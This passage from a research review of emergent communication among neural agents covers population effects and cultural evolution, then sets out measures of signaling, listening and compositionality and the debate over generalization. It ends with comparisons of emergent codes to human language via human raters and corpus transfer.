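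### Why larger populations often made no difference

In experiments with people, larger groups have developed more structured codes. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the same happens in populations of neural agents, using up to 1.4 million photographs and 1,024 candidates per round.

They first found that many earlier games had been so easy that good and bad codes scored about the same. Pairs trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7% when tested with 16, but scored 87%, 93% and 96% respectively when tested with 1,024. Training with so many candidates was unstable until the researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes in the sender's behavior, which raised average training accuracy from 76% to 98%.

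Even in this harder game, larger populations brought little or no consistent benefit. They helped only when the researchers used the differences among their members. In one method, the other senders imitated the most successful one. In the other, receivers voted on the answer. Chaabouni and colleagues report that, even compared with their best single pair, these methods produced more robust codes, some of which were also easier to learn.

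Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, suspected that population size had no effect because all the agents learned at the same speed. They first confirmed that larger populations of identical agents did no better in a reconstruction game with 256 objects. Then they gave each agent its own probability of updating its weights after a game.

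With two senders and two receivers, the results depended on the ratio of their learning speeds rather than the absolute speeds. When senders learned faster than receivers, their codes were more alike and more compositional, had fewer synonyms, and worked better for new objects. When receivers learned faster, the reverse happened. The researchers reason that a receiver that quickly learns any unambiguous code puts no pressure on the sender to develop an orderly one, while a slow receiver forces the sender to keep to messages the receiver can already interpret.

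Rita and colleagues then drew each agent's speed at random. As populations grew from 2 senders and 2 receivers to 20 of each, compositionality rose by 22% on average, and the senders' codes became much more alike. But even the large populations scored below the best group of two senders and two receivers. They suggest that larger populations do better because they are more likely to include very slow receivers. If so, size matters only because it makes useful differences in speed more likely, and researchers can create those differences directly in a small group.

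In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) argue that population size has little effect in the usual setup because each receiver adapts to every sender it meets. Senders can then keep separate codes, as long as no two of them use the same message for different objects. The channel in their experiments had about ten trillion possible messages, and 20 senders with entirely separate codes for 10,000 objects would need only 200,000. The researchers also showed mathematically that, once training has settled, a fully connected population of any size solves essentially the same problem as a single sender-receiver pair.

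Michel and colleagues' remedy, called partitioning, pairs each receiver with one sender and trains it only on that sender's messages. Senders still earn reward from other receivers, but those receivers no longer adapt to them, so the senders have to move toward a common code. To test this, Michel and colleagues arranged 20 sender-receiver pairs in a ring, trained them only with their neighbors, and then tested them with partners they had not trained with.

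| Inputs and training | Success with training partners | Success with new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, usual | 97% | 5% |
| Photographs, partitioned | 99.8% | 96% |
| Abstract objects, usual | 99.9% | 8% |
| Abstract objects, partitioned | 99.8% | 40% |

The result for photographs strongly supports their explanation, because only the receivers' training changed while the population and its connections stayed the same. With abstract objects, success with new partners varied widely between pairs. Michel and colleagues also report that larger partitioned populations developed more compositional codes.

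### Cultural evolution among agents that send and receive

In the experiments on population size, each agent either sent messages or received them, but never both. Toquebiau and colleagues instead studied populations in which each agent does both and can reuse what it has learned from others. In what they call cultural evolution, agents try out symbols, and the successful ones spread because other agents copy them.

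In each round, the program picks two agents at random and shows them a scene with two to ten objects. The sender refers to one of them with a single symbol. If communication succeeds, the sender becomes more likely to use that symbol in similar scenes, and if it fails, the sender doesn't change. Either way, the receiver learns which object was meant and also learns to imitate the sender's choice of symbol. Each agent uses the same small networks for sending and receiving, so what it learns in one role affects its behavior in the other.

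The main measure is conventionality, the probability that two random agents choose the same symbol for the same object in the same scene. If $u_w$ of $N$ agents choose symbol $w$, it equals

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_w u_w(u_w-1).$$

For example, if seven of ten agents choose one symbol and three choose another, conventionality is $(42+6)/90$, or 53%. The table shows success and conventionality for populations of ten after two million rounds.

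| Data | Full model | Without imitation | Fixed roles, no imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colors | 99% / 93% | 99.5% / 76% | 97% / 6% |
| Two everyday objects | 99.6% / 94% | 99% / 54% | 98% / 2% |
| Ten faces | 97% / 83% | 99% / 68% | 89% / 14% |
| Ten everyday scenes | 97% / 82% | 98% / 67% | 83% / 10% |

The last two columns show that letting agents play both roles made a large difference even without imitation. Imitation further increased conventionality, usually with a small drop in success. It did much less for agents with fixed roles, raising conventionality for faces only from 14% to 19%, because receivers that never send can't pass on what they copy. However, the agents that switched roles also used the same networks for both, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of switching roles from that of sharing networks. Bouchacourt and Baroni's fruit-and-tools agents also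 switched roles and still developed private codes, although that experiment had only two agents.

Population size had little effect. After the same number of rounds per agent, conventionality was 91% with 10 agents, 92% with 100 and 92% with 1,000, while success fell slightly, from 99% to 96%. Vocabulary size also had little effect once it was large enough. Agents describing faces mostly used 31 to 35 symbols, with anywhere from 35 to 500 available. But when roles were fixed, a larger vocabulary made senders differ more in the symbols they used.

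To test whether conventions help newcomers, the researchers trained populations of 100 agents with different amounts of imitation until each population reached 95% success, then added a new receiver. The receiver needed about 10,000 rounds to reach 95% success in populations without imitation and fewer than 5,000 in those with the most imitation. Agents that imitated more also used fewer symbols, so the receiver may have learned faster partly because it had less to learn.

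One possible reason for the earlier failures is that researchers usually have two agents play a whole batch of rounds before either learns from them. Rita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues both used batches of 1,024 rounds. In Toquebiau and colleagues' game, batches of 10 to 500 rounds lowered both success and conventionality, and larger batches lowered them more. Agents also did worse when they stayed with one partner for many rounds, even if they learned after each round. Nobody has repeated the earlier experiments without batches to see whether population size would then matter.

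In earlier iterated learning experiments, one pair of agents passed a code to the next. Toquebiau and colleagues instead had many agents that learned separately pass a code among themselves. They describe their study as the first to do this without human language data, though Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did nearly the same with three foraging agents. The Toquebiau study goes further by measuring agreement in populations of up to 1,000 agents and showing what happens to agreement without imitation or exchangeable roles.

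### Separating transmission from population size

Transmission explains more of these results than population size does. Moving from two agents to three can turn private codes into a common one, but the experiments with exchangeable roles found little further benefit from adding agents. The best evidence that size matters beyond three agents is that larger partitioned populations develop more compositional languages, but this effect depends on preventing receivers from adapting to every sender.

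Agreement and structure also seem to have different causes. Agents agree on a code when what they learn from others changes what they send. The clearest gains in structure came when new senders learned from old ones, as in Ren and colleagues' comparison. Toquebiau and colleagues' results aren't evidence about structure, because each message had only one symbol.

It is still unclear why turnover leads to more structure, because replacing a receiver changes several things at once. The new receiver has to learn the code from scratch and lags behind the sender, like the slow learners in Rita and colleagues' experiment. It also hasn't overfitted to the training objects, and the sender explores more. In the earlier experiment by Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, resetting receivers and retraining them without overfitting led to more compositional codes, even though those receivers had fully caught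 up with the sender. So a code can become more structured without a slow receiver. A useful test would be to make a sender explore more at regular intervals while keeping its receiver. If the code became just as structured, ease of teaching would not be needed to explain Li and Bowling's result.

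## Tests of communication and of language structure

Researchers who compare codes across populations and generations must first establish whether receivers use the messages at all, and then measure how structured each code is. They can't answer either question from task success alone, so the field has developed separate measures for each.

### Signaling and listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into what the sender does and what the receiver does. Let $\bar{m}$, $\bar{o}$ and $\bar{a}$ be one agent's messages, observations and actions over a whole episode. The agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or its actions:

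$$\bar{m} \not\perp \bar{o} \quad \text{or} \quad \bar{m} \not\perp \bar{a}.$$

A receiver with policy $\pi$ shows positive listening if at least one message $m$ from another agent changes its expected course of action, compared with a blank message $\mathbf{0}$:

$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0.$$

Most agents with a channel meet both conditions to some degree, so it is more useful to measure how strongly they meet them. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) adds two stricter conditions. The first separates what a symbol signals from what only correlates with it. If most red objects are round, a symbol for red will also correlate with roundness, but it counts as signalling roundness only if it still depends on shape after researchers account for everything else the agent has seen and done. The second condition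 concerns the receiver's sensitivity, which is the number of alternative messages that would have led it to respond differently. A receiver that reacts to every symbol in the same way, and differently only to silence, passes the original test but has a sensitivity of only 1.

High scores mean less if researchers rewarded the agents for signaling and listening during training, as Eccles and colleagues did.

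### Messages that predicted actions but changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can signal without anyone listening. In each round of their game, two agents with partly overlapping interests saw two payoff tables, which gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions. One agent sent a symbol, the other replied with one, and then both acted at the same time. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 actions, and the channel had 4, 6 or 10 symbols. The agents did not communicate when the tables stayed the same in every round, but when each round had new random tables, they seemed to announce their next actions.

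The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Speaker consistency is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. With two actions and natural logarithms, it can't exceed 0.69. Trained agents scored 0.19 in the two-action games, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

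Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing each message with a random symbol before it arrived, so the agents couldn't influence each other through the channel. Their speaker consistency was still about the same.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols replace the messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
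| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows suggest the cause. Each agent had one network with two outputs, one for actions and one for messages. For the agent to choose good actions, the last layer shared by both outputs had to separate situations that called for different actions. The message output therefore tended to produce different symbols for different actions, even when its own weights were random. Giving messages their own network removed most of the effect.

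This information was of little use to the receivers. Both agents could see both payoff tables, and a separate network trained to predict the partner's action did about as well without the message as with it. The average reward in the two-action games was 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with random ones.

Agents commonly choose messages and actions with shared layers, and the same problem could arise wherever they do. It also limits what researchers can learn from the usual practice of listing which messages go with which observations. Such a list can show what a sender's symbols correlate with, but it gives no information about the receiver.

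### Measuring a message's influence

A simple test of the receiver uses the formula for speaker consistency but lets $a$ be the receiver's action. This measure, instantaneous coordination, counts how often each message and action occur together over all rounds. It can miss a receiver that responds to every message if the right response depends on the situation.

Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and in both of them the sender sends A or B with equal probability. In context 1, the receiver copies the message, choosing act 1 after A and act 2 after B. In context 2, it does the opposite. Over all rounds, each of the four combinations of message and act occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is

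$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

Within either context, only two combinations occur, each half the time:

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The message determines the action in every round, but this dependence can't be seen when the rounds are pooled. Random payoff tables cause the same problem, because the best reply to a partner's announced action changes with the table.

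Instantaneous coordination can also be too high. If both agents see the same payoffs, the message and the receiver's action can both depend on them and so correlate even if the receiver ignores the message. To avoid both problems, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. For each game, the program tries every possible message while holding everything else fixed, and records the receiver's action probabilities. The measure is the mutual information within a game, averaged over $T$ games:

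$$CIC = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p_i(a,m)\,\log\frac{p_i(a,m)}{p_i(a)\,p_i(m)}, \qquad p_i(a,m) = \pi_{\text{receiver}}(a \mid o_i, m)\;\pi_{\text{sender}}(m \mid o_i').$$

Here $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are the receiver's and the sender's observations in game $i$. In the matrix games, causal influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight. By the formula, a message without influence should score 0, but the reported minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols (1.386 for four symbols). Only the distance from that minimum is therefore informative, and it averaged 0.022 in the two-action games.

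The formula also fails to detect influence when a sender always sends the same symbol for a given observation. Only one message then has nonzero probability within each game, so the mutual information is 0, even if the receiver would have acted differently after any other symbol. A perfect signaling system in Lewis's game would therefore score 0. Giving every message equal weight in the calculation would fix this, because the score would then depend only on how the receiver responds.

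Even a corrected score wouldn't be enough to show communication, since a receiver can respond to noise. For example, two agents might use a random symbol like a coin toss to decide who goes first. Showing communication therefore requires a test of signaling as well as a test of listening.

### Why blocking the channel is weak evidence

A common test is to train agents with a channel, block it, and see whether the reward falls. Lowe and colleagues warn that a fall doesn't show that the messages were useful. Neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and an agent may never have received the row of zeros that replaces a blocked message. In the matrix games, the network weights on the messages were about as large as those on the payoffs, although the messages had almost no influence. Blocking them could therefore disrupt the agent's calculations without removing any useful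 information. The formal definition of positive listening has the same weakness because it uses a row of zeros for comparison.

Training a second set of agents without a channel, as Cao and colleagues did for bargaining, avoids this problem. But even if both sets earn the same reward, the agents with a channel may be communicating, because the agents without one may have found a different way to coordinate.

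Researchers can also shuffle messages among rounds, as in the number game and Capone's experiment with rules. The receiver still gets familiar messages, but they no longer match the situation. A fall in success is better evidence that the content mattered, although some pairings of message and situation may still be new to the receiver.

### Distances between meanings and messages

Once researchers know that a code works, they can ask how it is organized. The most common measure is topographic similarity, which Peters and colleagues trace to Brighton and Kirby's earlier research on language evolution. To calculate it, researchers:

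1. take a sample of meanings and the sender's message for each;
2. measure the distance between the meanings in every pair, for example by counting the attributes that differ;
3. measure the distance between the two messages, usually as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other;
4. calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of the two sets of distances.

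Suppose objects have two attributes with values 0 and 1, and the sender uses ac for (0,0), ad for (0,1), bc for (1,0) and bd for (1,1). The first symbol gives the first attribute and the second symbol gives the second. In each of the six pairs of objects, the number of attributes that differ equals the number of symbols that differ, so the correlation between the two numbers is 1.

Now exchange the last two messages, so that bd means (1,0) and bc means (1,1).

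| Pair of meanings | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ, first code | Symbols that differ, second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation for the second code is −0.5, although both codes identify every object. The second code's first symbol still gives the first attribute, and its second symbol indicates whether the two attributes are equal. Someone could learn that rule quickly, but the code scores worse than a typical random code.

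The result also depends on how researchers define distance. For images, they can count differing attributes or compare the features that the agents' networks extract. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that such features can drift far from human categories, so a high score based on them doesn't show that messages follow attributes people would recognize. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) found that topographic similarity correlates strongly with how similar the two agents' internal representations are. A rising score may therefore partly reflect agents adjusting to each other.

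### Positions and symbols

Topographic similarity doesn't indicate what kind of structure a code has. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues introduced two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement is high when each position in the message carries information about just one attribute:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

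Here $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$ of a message of length $L$, and $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the attributes it carries the most and second-most information about. $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times each symbol occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

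The two codes above, and a third in which the order of symbols varies, show how far the measures can disagree.

| Messages for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag-of-symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac, ad, bc, bd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ac, ad, bd, bc | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ac, ad, cb, bd | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

In the third code, each symbol has one meaning wherever it appears, so the code gets the maximum score only on the bag-of-symbols measure. None of the three measures can replace the others. Across the successful runs of Chaabouni and colleagues, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement was only 0.08.

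A code can have a perfect positional disentanglement score of 1 even if the receiver can't identify the objects. For example, if four objects have two attributes with two values each, and their messages are ac, ac, bd and bd, both positions encode the first attribute and neither encodes the second. The receiver then can't distinguish objects that differ only in the second attribute. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside positional disentanglement.

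Synonyms cause the opposite error. If the sender uses the first code but replaces a with e half the time, positional disentanglement falls from 1 to 0.83, even though each symbol still has one fixed meaning. The score falls because the choice between a and e adds entropy without adding information about the object. *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* notes that human languages also offer several ways of saying the same thing, and argues that emergent codes with such variation can be compositional even when they score low.

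Boldt and Mortensen describe another approach, tree reconstruction error, which Andreas introduced in 2019. Researchers fit an explicitly compositional model to the agents' code and measure how much of the code it fails to reproduce. The error depends on how the model is allowed to combine parts.

### Generalization without compositionality

Lazaridou and Baroni write that the field is interested in compositionality because it is a basic feature of human language with unclear origins, and because many researchers assumed that agents need it to describe new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues tested that assumption with a reconstruction game. Each input had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 possible values. Messages had three to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 5 to 100, always enough to give every input its own message. They trained agents on 90% of the inputs, tested them on the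 rest, and analyzed only runs with training accuracy above 99.9%.

Accuracy on new inputs rose with the number of possible inputs (correlation 0.86) and was almost perfect for the largest sets. Seeing each value combined with many others improved accuracy even when the number of training examples stayed the same. Small experiments such as Task & Talk, which has 64 objects, may therefore make neural agents look worse at generalizing than they are.

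Chaabouni and colleagues then looked for a link between structure and accuracy on new inputs. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy in only 4 of 141 settings. They used a 1% significance level, so with three measures per setting, chance would produce about four significant correlations. However, most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs only a correlation of about 0.8 or higher counts as significant, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate link.

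The individual codes are better evidence that agents can generalize even when their code scores low on all these measures. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each, runs with more than 98% accuracy on new inputs had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one of the more orderly codes by shuffling symbols among its three-symbol messages. With only the third symbol intact, the receiver got the first attribute right 89% of the time. With only the second intact, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time. The first symbol was useless alone, but adding it to either of the others resolved the remaining ambiguities and raised accuracy on the relevant attribute to 100%. The researchers call this "leaky disentanglement" and compare it to ambiguous words whose meaning becomes clear in a phrase.

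Codes with high positional disentanglement usually generalized well. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new inputs. The same was true of 50% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% of those that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity. These figures combine settings of very different sizes, so they may partly reflect which settings produced high scores.

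Structure made a larger difference for new receivers. The researchers froze senders that generalized well and trained new receivers on their codes. For receivers with the original design, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new inputs. For a receiver with a different type of network, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50.

### The dispute over the link

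Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, replaced the learning sender with two codes written by hand. Each input was a pair of numbers, each with 31 possible values. The compositional code sent the two numbers unchanged. The entangled code sent their difference and their sum, wrapped around to stay within the range, so the pair (5, 3) became 2 and 8. A new receiver learned one of the codes and was then tested on pairs it hadn't seen.

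| Receiver's task | Accuracy, compositional code | Accuracy, entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Output the two numbers | 97% | 8% |
| Output their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Output two other combinations of the numbers | 0% | 0% |

The receiver generalized when the symbols matched the answers it had to give. In another test, receivers had to locate points on a plane. Rotating the coordinates used in the code by 45 degrees made little difference, because a network can easily undo the rotation. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that compositionality has no special value apart from the task.

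The first row also supports the opposite side, because the compositional code did far better when the receiver had to recover the attributes themselves, as most games require. Entangled codes did generalize in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, but those codes had developed together with their receivers. A receiver that has to learn a finished code seems to depend more on the code's structure. If so, compositionality matters more for whether new agents can learn a code than for whether a trained pair can communicate about new things.

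Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, object that random test sets are too easy. If an agent has seen each value in about 90 combinations, it may not need a compositional code to handle a new one. They repeated the game with two attributes of 100 values each, but let the value 0 appear in only three training examples: (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). The hard test used every other pair containing a 0. They also compared the original networks with an attention-based design that had done well on similar tests.

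| Network design | Ordinary test | Hard test | Positional disentanglement | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| With attention | 98% | 42% | 0.71 | 0.83 |

No run with low scores on both measures did well on the hard test, but many runs with high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalization, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had suggested.

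The hard test is an improvement, but the conclusion is too strong. All the successes came from one network design, which may have produced both the orderly codes and the better generalization. A control experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Receivers trained on a perfectly regular code written by hand got 44% right on the hard test with the original design and 100% with the attention design, so the original agents would have done poorly whatever code they had developed.

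Other results vary with the setup. Denamganaï and Walker, who found no correlation in image games, also found that how they split combinations between training and testing changed the results for images but not for lists of attributes. *Searching for Structure* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.735 between topographic similarity and generalization, but its agents were language models that had already learned from human text. The dispute is partly about different abilities, since a new combination of familiar values is easier to handle than a value seen only two or three times.

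### Whether compositionality deserves so much attention

LaCroix argues against compositionality as a target partly on evolutionary grounds. If the few monkeys with possibly compositional calls inherited the ability from an ancestor they shared with the great apes, the ability must have existed about 25 million years ago and then disappeared in nearly all of that ancestor's descendants. He also cites neural networks that learned "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" but failed on "jump twice", and suggests they failed because compositional communication is the wrong goal.

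In the control experiment by Auersperger and Pecina, networks of one design failed on new combinations even with a perfectly regular code, while networks of another design succeeded. This suggests a simpler explanation, that failures like the one with "jump twice" may be a fault of the network and provide little evidence about the goal. The evolutionary argument is harder to answer for anyone who uses these simulations to explain how language began gradually, but it doesn't affect the finding that new receivers learn orderly codes faster.

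Kharitonov and Baroni reach a similar conclusion for a practical reason. They suspect the interest in compositionality comes from a "human-centric bias" and advise researchers to aim directly for codes that agents can learn quickly, pass on and use for new things. Auersperger and Pecina reply that the same underlying features of the world matter in many tasks. Languages have a word for "water" but not one for "water while the wind is blowing", because the first is more useful. This is a good reason to expect compositional codes among agents that face many tasks, but most agents in these experiments face only one.

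The advice to measure the desired ability directly is sound. Researchers can test whether newcomers can learn a code by training new receivers on it, and whether agents can communicate about new combinations by withholding some from training. Compositionality measures are still useful for explaining the results and for finding codes that people might be able to read.

### Learning concepts before combining them

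"Composition through Decomposition" (*CtD*), by Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, trains agents in two steps. In the first, the agents build a codebook over rounds in which several targets share exactly one concept. For example, the sender might see a blue circle and a blue square, so the only useful thing to convey is "blue". In the second step, the targets share several concepts, and the sender describes them with several symbols from the codebook. The test uses combinations of concepts absent from training.

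In the table, "best match" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the symbols can be paired with human concepts.

| Data | Accuracy, second step only | Accuracy, both steps | Accuracy, first step only | Best match, second step only | Best match, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract objects with five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Colored shapes | 26% | 99% | 81% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
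| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 81% | 89% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98% | 95% | 48% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

For the abstract objects, agents that had learned only single concepts could immediately describe new combinations of five. Learning the single concepts required at least two targets per round. With one target, the code's structure was close to random, probably because nothing indicated which of the object's features mattered. The results were less clear for everyday photographs with several objects.

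Agents that skipped the first step also succeeded without compositionality on the QR codes, in which the attributes don't correspond to visible parts of the image. They reached 98% accuracy on new combinations with messages that hardly matched the concepts. Each combination fits only one QR code in this data, so the agents could compare visual detail without working out the attributes.

The code for abstract objects also shows why researchers need measures that suit the code. It had a perfect best-match score and 0.98 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement, but only 0.05 for positional disentanglement, because the sender's symbols had fixed meanings and no fixed order. The positional score alone would have made a nearly perfect compositional code look unstructured.

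The code is emergent in the sense that nobody assigned symbols to concepts. But the researchers chose the concepts by deciding which targets to group together, and they matched the vocabulary size to the number of concepts and the message length to the number of concepts per description. Like the small vocabularies in Task & Talk, these choices rule out many other codes. The experiment shows a way to teach agents a compositional code, but it does not show whether agents would discover the concepts themselves.

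### Automatic detection of rules

A single score doesn't show what any message means. Vanderplaetse and colleagues automated part of the work of interpreting messages with an algorithm called ASRD. ASRD groups messages by an attribute of the image, such as all images with a circle, and looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. If several positions vary together, it treats them as one unit. It then discards positions that never change in any message. Researchers can also supply broader properties, such as whether both shapes are filled.

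They applied ASRD to populations of ten senders and ten receivers. One dataset had 100 arrangements of two shapes, 20 of them new to the agents. With one image-processing method, messages had ten positions, but seven held the same symbol in every message. ASRD found that the symbol 10 in all three remaining positions meant that the shapes were both filled but different. It found no symbol for how the shapes were placed relative to each other, which helps explain why receivers chose the right image only 24% of the time.

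On photographs of people, animals and round objects, accuracy was about 95%, but topographic similarity was practically zero. ASRD still found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. For one sender, the rules mostly linked a whole sequence of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". A sequence like this is closer to a name than to a phrase, so a large number of rules isn't evidence of compositionality.

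ASRD can find only the attributes and properties that researchers supply. It also requires symbols to stay in fixed positions, so it would probably miss most of the structure in the free-order code from *CtD*. Because the algorithm compares messages only with images, its rules describe signaling. To test whether receivers follow a rule, researchers would have to change the relevant symbols and check whether the receivers' choices change as predicted.

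### Matching the measure to the claim

The table lists the claim that a high score on each measure supports, along with another possible cause or limitation.

| Measure | Claim it supports | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Messages are related to the sender's own actions | Shared network layers can produce this without any listener |
| Instantaneous coordination | Messages are related to the receiver's actions | Both may depend on something that both agents see |
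| Causal influence | Changing a message changes the receiver's next action | The messages may be random |
| Higher reward than agents trained without a channel | The channel helps with the task | The agents may have larger networks |
| Topographic similarity | Similar meanings tend to have similar messages | The result depends on how researchers measure distance |
| Positional disentanglement | Each position mostly concerns one attribute | Some attributes may be missing from the messages |
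| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | The count of each symbol mostly concerns one attribute | Some attributes may be missing from the messages |
| Accuracy on withheld combinations | The trained agents can communicate about new combinations | The code may be entangled |
| Fast learning by new receivers | Outsiders can learn the code | The code may distinguish only a few things |
| Rules found by ASRD | Particular symbols go with particular attributes | Receivers may not use them |

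## Comparisons with human language

A code could do well on all of these measures and still be useless to a person. Researchers have compared emergent codes with human language directly by asking people to interpret the messages and by testing whether the messages help a program learn a human language. They have also trained agents on human language and game reward together to see whether the agents keep using the language as people do.

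### People as receivers

People cannot tell what the symbols in the original photograph game mean, so Lazaridou and colleagues taught their sender some English. It spent half its time playing the game and half learning to label photographs with 100 object names. Each name corresponded to one of its 100 symbols, and both tasks used the same image-processing layer.

The agents still succeeded in every round. The sender used 88 symbols instead of 38, and purity rose from 41% to 70%. In 632 test pairs, the sender had already learned the target object's name. It sent that name in 47% of these pairs, compared with 1% by chance.

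The researchers then repeated the training with a game that used regions cut from everyday photographs, and asked people to take the receiver's place. Each rater saw two pictures and the sender's word, and chose the picture more closely related to the word. Raters picked the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Most targets had no exact name among the sender's 100 words. All ten raters matched "dolphin" to a stretch of sea, and eight of ten matched "fence" to a patch of land.

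This test was somewhat generous because it included only rounds in which the trained receiver had found the target. It shows that a little English can make a code partly readable, but it doesn't show whether codes without any English are readable. Tucker and colleagues tested messages without labels and reported that people understood learned symbols better than one-hot ones.

### Corpus transfer

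A language model can take the place of the human reader. If emergent messages resemble human language, practice on them should help the model learn a human language from a small amount of text. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, tested this as follows:

1. They trained a sender and a receiver on a referential game with photographs.
2. The sender described a large set of photographs, which produced a corpus of messages.
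3. A new language model learned to predict the next symbol in this corpus.
4. The same model then trained on two million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia in one human language.
5. The researchers compared its predictions of new text with those of models that had skipped step 3 or had used other material for it.

Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among. With two million emergent symbols in step 3, perplexity was 24.6% lower on average across ten languages than without that step. The same amount of Spanish text helped less. But extending the emergent corpus to 30 million symbols lowered perplexity by only another 2.4%, while extending the Spanish corpus lowered it by 23.8%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the emergent messages are easy to learn from because they are simple and repetitive, which also limits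 how much a model can learn from them.

The controls show where the benefit came from. These models had 15 million symbols in step 3.

| Material in step 3 | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Emergent messages | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages with their symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random numbers instead of photographs | 245 | 489 |
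| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

Yao and colleagues take the third row as evidence of sentence structure, since shuffling made the messages less useful. But shuffled messages still kept about 80% of the benefit for Romanian and almost 90% for Hebrew, where the difference was within the variation between runs. Most of the benefit must therefore come from which symbols occur and which occur together, and little from anything like word order.

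Training on meaningless strings of nested brackets also improved predictions, so better predictions don't show that the meanings of the emergent messages were useful. The researchers therefore tried captioning photographs, a task that depends on meaning. With only 5,000 English captions to learn from, a model scored 30.8 on a standard measure. Training first on emergent captions raised the score to 35.7, and training first on 2.8 million English captions raised it to 48.0. With the full set of about 500,000 captions, neither kind of earlier training helped much.

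The study also gives a reason to doubt topographic similarity as a measure of how closely a code resembles human language. Across 200 snapshots of senders in training, its correlation with transfer was 0.03 for Romanian and 0.003 for Hebrew. Accuracy in the game correlated much more strongly, at 0.67 and 0.74. Yao and colleagues point out that a perfectly regular code for evenly mixed colors and shapes would look almost random as text, because the first symbol would not help to predict the second, whereas in human text some words and combinations are far more common than others.

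### XferBench and ELCC

Yao and colleagues' test of transfer quality needed photographs with captions, which most emergent codes don't have. *XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned corpus transfer into a standard test that needs only a file of messages. A small language model trains on 15 million emergent symbols, with the corpus repeated if it is shorter. The program then resets the model's stored information about individual symbols, so only more general patterns can carry over. Next, the model trains separately on each of ten human languages. The score is its average prediction error (cross-entropy) on new text, so lower is better.

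| Material in the first stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Seven human languages | 5.18 to 5.25 |
| Best of six emergent codes | 5.30 |
| Nested brackets, two versions | 5.34 and 5.36 |
| The other five emergent codes | 5.36 to 5.38 |
| None | 5.43 |
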